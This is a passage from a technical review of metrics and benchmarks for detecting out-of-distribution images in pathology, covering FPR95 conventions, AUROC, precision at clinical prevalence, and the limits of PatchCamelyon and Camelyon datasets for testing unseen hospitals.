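Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of positives that a detector identifies as positive. The false positive rate is the share of negatives that it wrongly identifies as positive. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where recall is 95%, so it depends on which images count as positives:

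- **With ID images as positives**, the threshold accepts 95% of ID images, and FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector also accepts. These are missed OOD images.
- **With OOD images as positives**, the threshold catches 95% of OOD images, and FPR95 is the share of ID images that the detector also flags. These are false alarms.

A lower false positive rate at 95% recall is better whichever class is treated as positive, and flagging at random gives 95% either way. The choice of positive class can change this rate but not AUROC, because swapping the classes and reversing the score leaves the same pairs correctly ranked.

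A worked example shows how far apart the two versions can be. Suppose the scores of ID images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of OOD images follow one with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 2. The difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score then has mean 1.5 and variance 1² + 2² = 5. Writing Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z:

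AUROC = Φ(1.5 / √5) ≈ 0.75

With ID images as positives, the threshold is 1.645, because 95% of a standard normal distribution lies below that value:

FPR95 = Φ((1.645 − 1.5) / 2) ≈ 0.53

With OOD images as positives, the threshold has to fall to 1.5 − 1.645 × 2 = −1.79 before the detector catches 95% of them:

FPR95 = 1 − Φ(−1.79) ≈ 0.96

Both numbers are accurate. The detector catches nearly half of the OOD images with few false positives, but to catch almost all of them it has to flag almost every image. The OOD scores are so spread out that some OOD images rank as more familiar than nearly all ID images. At a threshold of −1.79, the detector does slightly worse than flagging at random.

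AUROC does not capture this kind of difference. A second detector whose OOD scores have mean 0.95 and standard deviation 1 also has an AUROC of 0.75, but both versions of its FPR95 are about 76%. At a threshold that flags 5% of ID images, the second detector flags 24% of OOD images and the first flags 47%.

### Which version do papers and software use?

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, which introduced ODIN, treats ID images as the positives. Many later papers do the same, including *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) and the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024). The survey describes FPR95 as a sign of how prone a model is to false alarms. With ID images as the positives, that description is misleading for a clinic, because each false positive is an unfamiliar slide that triggered no alarm.

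OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark for photographs, changed its definition of FPR95 between versions. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) counted ID images as positives, while *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) counts OOD images as positives, citing Hendrycks and Gimpel as precedent. Under these definitions, FPR95 values from the two versions are not comparable.

Gutbrod and colleagues follow OpenOOD in treating OOD images as positives, but then describe FPR95 as the false positive rate when 95% of ID data is correctly classified, which would make ID images the positives. Their results show that the positives are OOD images. The rates for dividing cells include 0.80%, 1.20%, 1.99% and 3.59%, which are 2, 3, 5 and 9 images out of 251. The ID test set has 251 images and most of the OOD sets have thousands, so the false positives are ID images. The multi-layer Mahalanobis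 detector, which had an AUROC of 0.715 for a new tumour type from the same laboratory and scanner, would therefore have to flag 84% of ID images to catch 95% of the images of that tumour.

Software libraries differ as much as papers do over which images count as positives. PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* counts OOD images as positives, although its documentation refers readers to the ODIN paper for FPR95. The `detectors` library counts ID images as positives. Torch-Uncertainty lets the user choose, and *metric utils*, a file of scoring functions on GitHub, uses whichever group of scores the programmer passes in first. Two teams could therefore run the same detector on the same images and publish false positive rates of 53% and 96%.

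Writing out both groups avoids the ambiguity, though the notation is clumsy. *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) uses FPR(S-OOD)@TPR(ID)=95, where S-OOD means images with a semantic shift.

### From rates to slides

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common OOD images are, but the share of flags that are correct does. Suppose a clinic runs the detector from the worked example on 10,000 slides, 100 of which are OOD, with a threshold that accepts 95% of ID slides. The detector wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 ID slides (5%) and correctly flags 47 of the 100 OOD slides, so 47 of its 542 flags, about 9%, are correct.

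The share of flags that are right is called precision. If π is the share of slides that are OOD:

precision = π × (share of OOD flagged) / [π × (share of OOD flagged) + (1 − π) × (share of ID flagged)]

Research test sets often contain as many OOD images as ID images, or more. With 5,000 of each, the same detector at the same threshold would raise 250 false alarms and about 2,360 correct ones, and its precision would be 90%. In the clinic, a stricter threshold raises precision but misses more OOD slides:

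| Threshold setting | Threshold | False alarms (of 9,900) | OOD slides caught (of 100) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95% of OOD slides | −1.79 | 9,536 | 95 | 1% |
| Accepts 50% of ID slides | 0 | 4,950 | 77 | 2% |
| Accepts 95% of ID slides | 1.64 | 495 | 47 | 9% |
| Accepts 99% of ID slides | 2.33 | 99 | 34 | 26% |
| Accepts 99.9% of ID slides | 3.09 | 10 | 21 | 68% |

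Which row is best depends on how serious a missed slide is compared with an unnecessary review. Accuracy would be a poor guide because it favors a detector that never flags anything. At the 95% setting, the detector makes 548 mistakes, including both misses and false alarms, so it classifies about 94.5% of slides correctly. A detector that never flagged anything would classify about 99% correctly.

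These figures are based on OOD slides arriving at random through the year. Slides showing a rare tumour may well arrive like that, but a new scanner makes every slide OOD at once. If slides from the new scanner had the OOD scores of the worked example, a laboratory that scans 500 slides a day would go from about 25 flags a day to about 236. Staff who watched the daily count would notice the change on the first day, even though the detector would miss more than half of the new scanner's slides.

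### Setting a threshold without OOD images

Developers need only held-out ID images to find the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) set their threshold at this level in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* and call it standard practice. They say they rely on ID data alone because nobody can anticipate every kind of OOD slide a model may be given.

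The threshold that catches 95% of OOD images is the 5th percentile of their scores, so finding it requires OOD images, and it changes with the kind of shift. It is −1.79 in the worked example, but would be 1.36 for a more obvious shift with OOD scores of mean 3 and standard deviation 1. FPR95 with OOD images as positives can still be useful for comparing detectors after the fact, but no clinic could have chosen that threshold in advance.

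Even a threshold based on ID images will keep accepting 95% of them only if their scores stay the same. The drift that Dunn and colleagues measured in one laboratory's staining over five days could easily change those scores. If every score in the worked example rose by 0.5, the old threshold would accept only 87% of ID slides, and the clinic would have about 1,250 false alarms instead of 495. If every score fell by 0.5, there would be fewer than 160 false alarms, but the detector would catch only 37 of the 100 OOD slides.

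Training hospitals can also differ from one another. A threshold that accepts 95% of the slides pooled from three training hospitals might accept 99% at two of them and 87% at the third. Pathologists at the third hospital would then see thirteen times as many false alarms per slide as those at the other two.

Resetting the threshold regularly on recent local slides keeps the number of false alarms steady, but it can also suppress the most important warnings. If the hospital has just bought a scanner whose slides the classifier labels poorly, resetting the threshold on those slides makes the detector accept 95% of them. Someone has to check that the classifier's labels are still accurate on recent slides before using them to reset the threshold.

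Published FPR95 values usually leave out the error in setting the threshold. The PyTorch-OOD and detectors libraries both calculate the threshold from the test scores themselves, so recall is 95% almost by construction. A threshold set in advance would miss that target, and by more when few ID images are available. Of the 251 ID test images used by Gutbrod and colleagues, only about 13 lie beyond the 95th percentile, and all 251 come from five slides. Uncertainty estimates therefore have to treat slides and sites, rather than patches, as the independent units.

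### The area under the precision-recall curve

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. The area under it, usually written AUPR or AUPRC, is the average precision over all levels of recall. AUPR-Out treats OOD images as positives, so its precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD. AUPR-In treats ID images as positives, so its precision is the share of accepted images that are ID.

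Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on how common the positives are. A random detector has an AUPR about equal to the share of positives in the test set. For the detector in the worked example, AUPR-Out is about 0.81 when half the images are OOD and about 0.29 when 1% are, although AUROC is 0.75 in both cases.

In one extreme case, Gutbrod and colleagues tested a variant of the Mahalanobis detector on roughly 16,000 images of an unfamiliar tumour type and 251 ID images. Its AUROC was 0.507, which is close to chance, but its AUPR-Out was 0.984 and its AUPR-In was 0.016. Both AUPR values reflect the proportions of OOD and ID images in the test set.

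Gutbrod and colleagues acknowledge that OOD images outnumber ID images by an average of 24 to 1 in this benchmark and 59 to 1 in the surgical one, while clinics mostly see ID images. Their main results use the harmonic mean of the two areas, 2ab / (a + b), which is low if either area is low, so an area of 0.984 cannot produce a high score by itself. The harmonic mean still depends on class balance, because the guessing detector scores about 0.03 here and would score about 0.5 in a balanced test. AUPR-Out is informative about a clinic only if the test set has roughly the clinic's share of OOD slides, or if the calculation reweights the images to match that share.

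### Objections and alternatives

One complaint about AUROC is that it gives equal weight to all false alarm rates. Half the width of the ROC curve covers thresholds that flag more than half of ID slides, which no laboratory would tolerate. FPR95 with ID images as positives avoids this because it is computed at one plausible threshold. But *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, calls that threshold arbitrary and uses the area under the threshold curve (AUTC) instead.

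AUTC rewards a wide gap between ID and OOD scores. The PyTorch-OOD code first rescales all scores to run from 0 to 1. It then plots the share of ID images flagged and the share of OOD images missed against the threshold, and averages the areas under the two curves. The area under the false alarm curve equals the mean ID score, and the area under the curve of misses equals 1 minus the mean OOD score, so apart from small numerical error:

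AUTC = ½ × (1 + mean ID score − mean OOD score)

An AUTC of zero is perfect, and 0.5 means that the two averages are equal. The case for AUTC is that a wide gap between the averages lets a detector tolerate a badly placed or drifting threshold, and AUROC does not measure that gap.

The gap depends on the scale of the scores. If the scores in the worked example run from −4 to 8, the gap of 1.5 becomes 0.125 after rescaling, and AUTC is about 0.44. Adding one badly damaged slide with a score of 20 worsens AUTC to about 0.47, even though the raw scores of the other slides haven't changed. Taking the logarithm of a positive score can also change AUTC, even though the same images are flagged once the threshold is converted to match. AUTC is therefore a doubtful way to compare energy with, say, the Mahalanobis distance.

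*OOD-RL-Bench* uses AUROC as its main measure, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common anomalies are, and AUPR as a secondary one. AUPR can show what AUROC misses. In balanced comparisons, where guessing gives about 0.5 on both measures, one detector had an AUROC of 0.495 and an AUPR of 0.556. Its overall ranking was no better than chance, but some of its highest scores were probably more reliable than chance.

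Zhang and colleagues also use AUROC for their main results, but they define the formal aim of detection as minimising "open space risk", the OOD share of all accepted images when ID and OOD images are counted as equally common. In the worked example this risk is 0.53 / (0.53 + 0.95), or about 36%. In the clinic, where OOD slides are rare, 53 of the 9,458 accepted slides are OOD, or 0.6%, compared with 1% without a detector. A detector could do well on this measure alone by accepting only a handful of very typical slides and sending the rest to a pathologist.

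Another objection is that AUROC and FPR95 leave out images, or parts of images, that never get a score. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) raises this objection for software that draws boxes around objects in photographs. If the software draws no box around an unfamiliar object, that object never enters either metric, so a system can score well while missing many of the objects it should flag. The proposed replacements, such as average precision for unknown objects, compare the boxes with the true positions of those objects. The objection doesn't directly apply to a patch classifier, which scores every patch it receives, but it does apply to a slide-level system that first discards patches it takes for background, because that system may also discard unfamiliar tissue.

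AUROC and FPR95 also don't measure whether the classifier's labels are right. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* therefore reports the correct classification rate at a fixed false positive rate, CCR@FPR. This is the share of ID images that the detector accepts and the classifier labels correctly, at a threshold that accepts a chosen share of OOD images. In the worked example, a threshold that accepts 10% of OOD images accepts only 14% of ID images, so CCR@FPR would be 14% even if the classifier labeled every ID image correctly. Like FPR95 with OOD images as positives, this measure needs OOD images to set its threshold.

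CCR@FPR still counts every accepted OOD image as a mistake, which is questionable for covariate shift, where the classifier may label the image correctly. *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* sets the threshold to accept 95% of correctly classified ID images, then reports separately how many correctly classified and how many misclassified covariate-shifted images the detector accepts. The prediction rejection ratio is also based on the classifier's errors, regardless of where the images come from.

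## How is PatchCamelyon used to test detectors, and what can it not test?

AUROC and FPR95 both compare two groups of images, so interpreting either requires knowing what is in each group. PatchCamelyon (PCam) supplies the in-distribution (ID) group, which consists of small patches of lymph node from two Dutch hospitals. The out-of-distribution images must come from elsewhere, and so far researchers have used photographs, handwritten digits, blood cells and tissue from other organs. No published test with PCam as the ID data appears to isolate the change a clinic is most likely to meet, which is the same kind of tissue, stained with the same dyes, from a hospital absent from the classifier's training data.

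### Where the patches come from

Veeling, Linmans and colleagues (2018), in *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology*, made the dataset to test a network that treats rotated and mirrored copies of a patch consistently. They cut the patches from Camelyon16, a public collection of 399 H&E slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, used in a 2016 competition to find metastases. (Older descriptions give 400, but one test slide was a duplicate.) In its documentation, *PatchCamelyon (PCam)*, Bas Veeling compares the dataset to MNIST and CIFAR-10, small standard sets of handwritten digits and photographs, respectively. A researcher can train a model on it in a couple of hours with one graphics processor, and Veeling suggests using it to study model uncertainty, among other topics.

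That convenience has made PatchCamelyon popular. Of the 73 studies reviewed in *Computational methods for metastasis detection in lymph nodes*, eight used it and 26 used Camelyon16 itself.

The dataset has 327,680 patches of 96 by 96 pixels. No slide contributes to more than one split, and the classes are almost exactly balanced, according to the counts in *A loss-based patch label denoising method for improving whole-slide image analysis*. The slide counts below follow from Veeling's description. He kept the competition's test slides for testing and set aside 20% of its 270 training slides for validation.

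| Split | Patches | Tumour | Normal | Slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 262,144 | 131,072 | 131,072 | about 216 |
| Validation | 32,768 | 16,369 | 16,399 | about 54 |
| Test | 32,768 | 16,377 | 16,391 | about 129 |

The 32,768 test patches come from 129 slides, an average of about 250 per slide, and all patches from a slide share the same stain and scanner. The effective sample size for studying staining is therefore much closer to 129 than to 32,768. For studying differences between hospitals it is two, because the slides come from only two hospitals.

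The scans have a resolution of about 0.243 microns per pixel, which Veeling and colleagues reduced fourfold in each direction, to 0.972. Each patch is about 93 microns wide and shows small groups of cells but not the fine texture inside a nucleus. Replacing sixteen pixels with one probably also removes some of the differences in noise, sharpness and compression between scanners. A detector that could recognise a new scanner at full resolution may therefore have less information to use in these patches.

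To choose the patches, Veeling first removed background by discarding any patch without a sufficiently saturated colour. A program then repeatedly picked a slide and drew either a tumour patch or a normal one from it, adjusting the odds of drawing a tumour patch to keep the classes balanced. It rejected some of these patches with the help of a small network. This procedure, called hard-negative mining, favours normal patches that a network tends to misclassify as tumour.

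This makes a sensible training set, but the "familiar" patches do not represent the tissue in a familiar slide. Half of them show tumour, although 240 of the 399 source slides contain no metastasis, and the normal half over-represents suspicious-looking tissue. A classifier will probably be less confident on these patches than on ordinary lymph node, which puts any detector based on confidence at a disadvantage. A threshold that accepts 95% of PatchCamelyon's test patches may not accept 95% of the patches on a whole slide from the same laboratory.

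### Flaws that affect a detection test

As in Camelyon17-WILDS, a patch is labelled "tumour" if its central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour. The centre is only a ninth of the area, so a patch can be mostly tumour and still be labelled "normal". At the edge of a metastasis, the label can depend on whether a single pixel, just under a micron wide, falls inside a hand-drawn outline.

Some outlines are also missing. Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018), in *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*, explain that when a slide held two consecutive sections of one lymph node, the annotators outlined metastases in only one of them. They list 15 slides that may contain unlabelled metastases, and Veeling's documentation does not mention excluding them. If they stayed in, hard-negative mining would tend to select the unlabelled tumour patches, because tumour labelled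 "normal" is a very hard negative for the small network. In *CAMELYON16 dataset*, Bandi describes an update that completes the annotation of one test slide, so PatchCamelyon may still use the incomplete version.

Sources disagree about the quality of the Camelyon slides. Litjens and colleagues had technicians inspect every scan and regarded all the glass slides as good enough for diagnosis because they came from routine care. *Towards a Comprehensive Benchmark for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis* (2024) reports blurred and poorly stained slides, treatment artefacts and wrong slide labels in the collections, and removes such slides. A few blurred training slides may help a classifier, but they widen the range of images a detector treats as familiar, so it may later accept blur that a pathologist would want to know about.

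PatchCamelyon also contains duplicated patches. According to *Latent Diffusion Models with Image-Derived Annotations for Enhanced AI-Assisted Cancer Diagnosis*, the version on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, leaves them all out. It has 220,025 labelled images and about 57,500 test images, some 50,000 fewer than the original. The sampling naturally produces duplicates, since a slide with a tiny metastasis has few tumour patches. They matter most for nearest-neighbour detectors, because with *k* = 5, five copies of one odd patch are enough to make similar patches look familiar.

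The same study removed another 3,157 of the labelled Kaggle images, about 1.4%, because they showed no tissue worth modelling. It is reasonable for a detector to flag a blank patch, but when PatchCamelyon is the ID data, each such flag counts as a false alarm. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID patches, such patches could account for more than a quarter of the permitted false alarms. *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits* (2023) offers one way to look for them, an automatic tool that ranks PatchCamelyon's patches by how likely they are to be near duplicates, off-topic or mislabelled. The ranking can help a person decide which patches to check first, but it doesn't estimate how many errors there are.

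The name PatchCamelyon does not always refer to the same images. *Sample Efficient Semantic Segmentation using Rotation Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Linmans, Winkens and colleagues, 2018) uses it for 300,000 patches of 320 by 320 pixels. The founding paper gives the split as 75%, 12.5% and 12.5%, while the published files have 80%, 10% and 10%. The Kaggle version's only annotation is one label per patch, so it does not record which slide each patch came from. If researchers set aside some of its labelled patches at random without knowing the source slides, they will almost certainly put patches from one slide on both sides of the split.

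### Both hospitals are on both sides of the split

Camelyon16's training and test sets both contain slides from Radboud University Medical Center in Nijmegen and University Medical Center Utrecht. The competition's website, CAMELYON16, describes the training slides as two sets, of 170 and 100 slides, and the test slides as a mixture from both hospitals. Owkin's *Fed-Camelyon16*, a version of the collection that keeps the hospitals separate, has 169 training and 74 test slides from Nijmegen, and 101 training and 55 test slides from Utrecht. Litjens and colleagues report totals of 249 slides from Nijmegen and 150 from Utrecht, compared with Owkin's 243 and 156, so the origin of a few slides is uncertain.

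Veeling's documentation does not give the number of validation slides from each hospital, but Veeling and colleagues divided slides at random for their own Camelyon16 experiments. If they drew PatchCamelyon's 54 validation slides the same way, the chance that all of them came from one hospital is below one in ten billion.

Keeping training and test slides separate stops a network from scoring well by memorising the look of one slide. But PatchCamelyon's test accuracy measures performance on new slides from the hospitals that supplied the training slides. The best network of Veeling and colleagues labelled 89.8% of the test patches correctly, so it made about 3,300 errors even though no test slide came from a new hospital.

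Slides from the two hospitals differ visibly. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) compares matched tissue from each side by side and notes that Utrecht's is markedly more purple. The hospitals also used different scanners. Veeling's documentation mentions a 40× objective for both, but *Head and Neck Cancer Detection in Digitized Whole-Slide Histology* gives 20× and 0.24 microns per pixel for Nijmegen, and 40× and 0.23 microns per pixel for Utrecht. If the latter figures are right, a nucleus from Utrecht is about 4% wider in pixels than an identical one from Nijmegen after the same fourfold reduction.

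Training on the official split exposes a classifier to all this colour variation, so a distance-based detector will accept a wide range of purples as in-distribution. It could easily fail to flag images from a third hospital whose colours fall between those of Nijmegen and Utrecht.

PatchCamelyon could still support a small test across hospitals, because each split has a separate file listing the slide each patch came from. The benchmark does not use these files. Slide names do not directly identify the hospital, so a researcher would also need a list matching slides to hospitals, such as the one behind Owkin's version. They could then train a classifier only on Nijmegen's patches and treat Utrecht's as OOD. The result would mix the effects of stain, scanner and scale. It would also cover only one pair of hospitals, with no third hospital on which to choose a detector beforehand. The test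 would still be closer to the clinical question than comparing lymph nodes with photographs.

### Three of the five Camelyon17 hospitals would be new

Camelyon17, the follow-up competition, looks like the obvious source of unfamiliar hospitals. It has 1,000 slides from five Dutch centres, 200 from each, but two of the centres are the ones in PatchCamelyon. Litjens and colleagues also record which scanner each centre's slides went through:

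| Centre | Already in PatchCamelyon? | Scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Radboud University Medical Center | Yes | 3DHistech Pannoramic Flash II 250, at Radboud |
| University Medical Center Utrecht | Yes | Hamamatsu NanoZoomer-XR |
| Canisius-Wilhelmina Hospital | No | 3DHistech Pannoramic Flash II 250, at Radboud |
| Rijnstate Hospital | No | 3DHistech Pannoramic Flash II 250, at Radboud |
| LabPON | No | Philips Ultrafast Scanner |

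For a classifier trained on PatchCamelyon, only LabPON adds both a new laboratory and a new scanner. Canisius-Wilhelmina and Rijnstate prepared and stained their own slides, but Radboud scanned them. If a detector flagged LabPON's slides but not those from the other two, it would most likely be responding to the scanner more than to the stain. File conversion could also explain the difference, because LabPON's slides needed a proprietary converter.

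Using the whole of Camelyon17 as the OOD set would be a mistake, because two of its five centres, Nijmegen and Utrecht, are already familiar. A detector should, roughly, flag patches from the three new centres and treat new slides from the familiar two like the old ones. If it did this perfectly, and each centre supplied the same number of patches, its AUROC would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and a detector that also flagged new slides from the familiar centres would score higher.

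A model trained on all of Camelyon17's training release may have been trained on tissue that is also in PatchCamelyon, because the organisers reused the Camelyon16 slides as training material for Camelyon17, according to CAMELYON17's *Downloading the data set*. Camelyon17-WILDS, the hospital benchmark of Koh and colleagues, draws on the same five centres as Camelyon17. The hospital that WILDS holds out is therefore an unseen site for a model trained on PatchCamelyon only if it isn't Nijmegen or Utrecht.

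The hospitals' slides also differ in how much tumour they contain. Camelyon17 includes slides whose only tumour is isolated cells or very small clusters, which Camelyon16 left out. Among the labelled slides, 25 of LabPON's 100 have a metastasis larger than 2 mm, compared with 11 of Rijnstate's, so a score that simply rises with the amount of tumour could separate some of these hospitals. Matching the patches for tumour content would remove this effect, but it requires detailed tumour outlines, which only ten slides per centre have, or 30 across the three new centres.

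### Cao and colleagues' test

The first broad test of detectors on PatchCamelyon was the 2020 benchmark by Cao and colleagues, who also covered chest X-rays and retinal photographs. They distinguish three reasons for rejecting an image:

- It is unrelated to the task, such as a photograph of a dog or an X-ray of a wrist given to a chest X-ray classifier.
- It is incorrectly prepared, for example blurred, taken from the wrong angle, or acquired under a different protocol.
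- It shows something missing from the training data because of how developers selected that data, such as a disease the classifier never saw.

A new scanner or staining recipe changes the acquisition protocol, so it would belong with the incorrectly prepared images. For histology, Cao and colleagues filled that category with two other datasets, ANHIR and IDC. Their unrelated images were digits, letters, clothes, everyday photographs, random noise and blood cells from a malaria study. They had no suitable histology images of an unseen disease, so they could not test that category, which proved hardest on chest X-rays.

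Cao and colleagues took a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet, a huge collection of photographs, and trained it further on PatchCamelyon. They compared three families of detectors. The first used only the images and measured the distance from a new image to 1,000 training images. The second used the classifier: softmax confidence, ODIN, Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours among the late features, a support vector machine fitted to the logits, and the binary classifier trained on example OOD images. The third used autoencoders trained separately on the ID images. The autoencoders worked on images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, which discards more than half the pixels of an already small PatchCamelyon patch.

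Cao and colleagues gave every detector some OOD examples before testing, to fit it or at least to set a threshold. For the unrelated images, they drew three OOD datasets at random as examples and tested on the rest. For the incorrectly prepared images, they had only two datasets, ANHIR and IDC, so they used one for examples and tested on the other, then swapped them. They repeated each evaluation ten times with new samples and kept equal numbers of ID and OOD images throughout.

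The ten trials show how much the result depends on the sample of images, but they offer limited reassurance because there are still only two possible pairings of example and test for ANHIR and IDC.

Cao and colleagues describe a random three-way split of every ID dataset and do not mention keeping PatchCamelyon's slides separate. If they split it patch by patch, the ID test patches came from slides that the classifier had trained on. These patches would resemble the training data more closely than patches from a new slide at the same hospital, which would somewhat help every detector that uses the classifier.

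Cao and colleagues report their histology results as bar charts of accuracy and area under the precision-recall curve, without AUROC or FPR95, so the results cannot go in the same table as later work. Their accuracy figures also depend on how well a threshold set on one OOD dataset suits another, which AUROC does not measure. The three best classifier-based detectors were more accurate than all the autoencoders on histology and chest X-rays, but not on retinal photographs. Cao and colleagues write that many methods performed adequately on unrelated and incorrectly prepared images in the X-ray and retinal evaluations. They do not mention histology there, which suggests that its results were weaker or less consistent, although their conclusion calls both kinds of image easy in general.

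Only two of the eleven results behind the study's recommendation of the binary classifier came from histology, and the ranking of detectors may differ between kinds of image. The study found nearly the opposite order from an earlier benchmark on everyday photographs, even though both used the same code for the methods they share.

### What changes besides the hospital

As far as anyone knows, the laboratories prepared the ANHIR and IDC slides properly, but the slides show different tissue from PatchCamelyon's.

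ANHIR comes from a competition in aligning images of neighbouring tissue sections that carry different dyes, and Cao and colleagues used its intestine and kidney images. IDC stands for invasive ductal carcinoma, the most common kind of breast cancer, and its patches show breast tissue instead of lymph node. Comparing them with the images a clinic would worry about makes the difficulty plain:

| Unfamiliar images | Organ | Dyes | Laboratory |
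|---|---|---|---|
| ANHIR | Intestine and kidney | Several | New |
| IDC | Breast | H&E | New |
| Lymph nodes from an unseen hospital | Lymph node | H&E | New |

A healthy lymph node consists largely of lymphocytes, small round cells with dark nuclei, packed closely together. Intestine, kidney and breast have far fewer of them. A detector that only counted small dark circles and flagged any patch with too few would do well on both of Cao and colleagues' tissue sets. It would be useless for detecting lymph node patches from a neighbouring hospital, because they contain just as many lymphocytes. A reader could not tell from the published scores whether a detector was counting cells in this way or responding to differences in the dyes.

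A detector could flag ANHIR images because of the organ, a dye other than H&E, or both, and a single score for the whole set doesn't show which. Special dyes are also the easier kind of unseen stain to detect.

A better comparison would use breast tissue and lymph nodes that both came from Nijmegen, which would show the effect of the organ. To show the effect of the laboratory, breast tissue from Nijmegen could be compared with breast tissue from the laboratory behind IDC. PatchCamelyon has no breast tissue, so neither comparison is possible with the dataset alone.

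### Photographs against lymph nodes

Le Bescond, Vakalopoulou and colleagues (2023), in *On the detection of Out-Of-Distribution samples in Multiple Instance Learning*, report AUROC and FPR95 with PatchCamelyon as the in-distribution (ID) data. Their classifier labels groups of about ten patches, called bags, instead of single patches. A bag is positive if at least one of its patches shows a metastasis. This imitates a common situation in which pathologists report whether a slide contains tumour but not where.

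A fixed ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, turns each patch into features. An attention layer learns how to weight the patches and passes the weighted average of their features to a linear classifier. The detectors score the whole bag. For OOD data, Le Bescond and colleagues filled bags with images from Places365 (photographs of scenes), SVHN (house numbers) and Textures (close-up photographs of surfaces). They tested five detectors described in earlier sections and DICE, which computes energy after removing the final-layer weights that contribute least. They took all settings from the papers that introduced the methods, so they used no OOD examples for tuning.

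Each cell below gives AUROC first, then FPR95:

| Detector | Places365 | SVHN | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.303 / 100% | 0.165 / 100% | 0.371 / 97.5% |
| Maximum logit | 0.344 / 100% | 0.185 / 100% | 0.424 / 95.75% |
| Energy | 0.354 / 100% | 0.189 / 100% | 0.444 / 94.5% |
| ODIN | 0.511 / 100% | 0.506 / 100% | 0.572 / 98% |
| DICE | 0.782 / 71.25% | 0.685 / 89.5% | 0.560 / 93% |
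| k-nearest neighbours | 0.926 / 37% | 0.990 / 1.75% | 0.982 / 6.25% |

Le Bescond and colleagues do not state whether ID or OOD bags are the positives for FPR95. Their percentages are consistent with either choice, because all are multiples of 0.25, or one bag in 400, and both groups contain 400 bags. The nearest-neighbour detector's 37% on scenes could therefore be the share of OOD bags it missed or the share of ID bags it wrongly flagged.

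Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.165, which means that a bag of house numbers usually got a more confident label than a bag of lymph node patches. This may be partly because the ID task was difficult. The classifier labelled only 78.25% of the lymph node bags correctly, so low confidence on them was reasonable. The fixed network may also have contributed, since it learned its features from photographs and could respond more strongly to photographs than to tissue. Strong responses can produce a large gap between the logits, and therefore high confidence, even when the image has nothing to do with tumours.

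Nearest neighbours avoids that problem by scaling every feature list to the same length and ignoring the classifier's output. It did far better at the easy task of telling lymph nodes from house numbers. But when the familiar images were handwritten digits and the unfamiliar ones were small pictures of clothing, it had an AUROC of 0.623, compared with 0.923 for softmax confidence. Le Bescond and colleagues suspect that it matters whether the feature network trains along with the classifier, as it did for the digits, or stays fixed.

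A detector that misses house numbers may still catch a slight change in eosin staining, so these results aren't a reliable minimum standard. A new stain can move a patch towards the boundary between tumour and normal and lower the classifier's confidence, while a photograph falls far from the boundary and raises it. Good results on photographs don't guarantee good results on new stains either, because features trained on ImageNet can easily separate photographs from tissue without registering a small change of colour within tissue. These tests are mainly useful for catching gross mistakes, such as loading the wrong file, and bugs in the detector's code.

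Testing on bags also differs from testing on single patches. Every image in an OOD bag was unfamiliar, so the detector could use evidence from about ten images. Slides from a new hospital are similar, because the stain and scanner affect every patch. But a fold or a stray piece of other tissue would affect only one or two patches, and averaging over the bag could hide it.

### The closest test to an unseen hospital

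Recent studies of OOD detection in pathology have mostly used ID data other than PatchCamelyon. Oh and colleagues used breast and colorectal images, Gutbrod and colleagues used images of dividing cells, and Kahya and colleagues used whole slides of lung. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging Using Multi-Exit Class Activation Maps* (2025) uses PathMNIST, a set of nine tissue types, as its histology data, with OOD images from clearly separate domains. Related work still uses PatchCamelyon. For example, in *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*, Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) use it to measure how well a classifier's probabilities match its accuracy. They use Camelyon17-WILDS to test a change of hospital, and don't evaluate an OOD detector on either dataset.

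The closest test to the missing one uses the same slides as PatchCamelyon but not its patches. *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology* trains networks on its own patches from Camelyon16's 270 training slides. It then compares 40,940 patches from the Camelyon16 test slides with 39,354 patches from 114 lymph node slides at a Swedish medical centre. Both groups share the same organ, dyes and classification task, and each has equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, so a detector cannot tell them apart by the presence of lymphocytes or the proportion of tumour patches.

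Even this comparison changes more than the laboratory. The scanner model is new for some of the Swedish slides but not necessarily all, because one model used there, the Hamamatsu NanoZoomer-XR, also scanned Utrecht's slides. The annotators differ too. One resident pathologist with four years' experience outlined the Swedish tumours, while two expert breast pathologists checked the Dutch ones. The difference in annotators matters little when judging whether a patch comes from Sweden, but it can matter a good deal when judging whether the classifier labelled the patch correctly.

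## Should a detector flag every slide from a new hospital, or only the mistakes made there?

A detector that could tell Swedish lymph node patches from Dutch ones would be good at recognising a new hospital. It might still be poor at finding the classifier's mistakes, because the classifier could label most Swedish patches correctly. Researchers disagree about which ability matters when a new hospital brings only covariate shift.

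Researchers mostly agree that a detector should flag semantic shift, because any label the classifier gives is then wrong. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, calls this the field's mainstream aim. It also mentions that some researchers want to reject inputs with covariate shift, because accuracy usually falls a lot on them. The survey lets the meaning of "distribution" depend on the application, so it doesn't settle what a hospital should do about a new scanner.

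### Flag the shift itself

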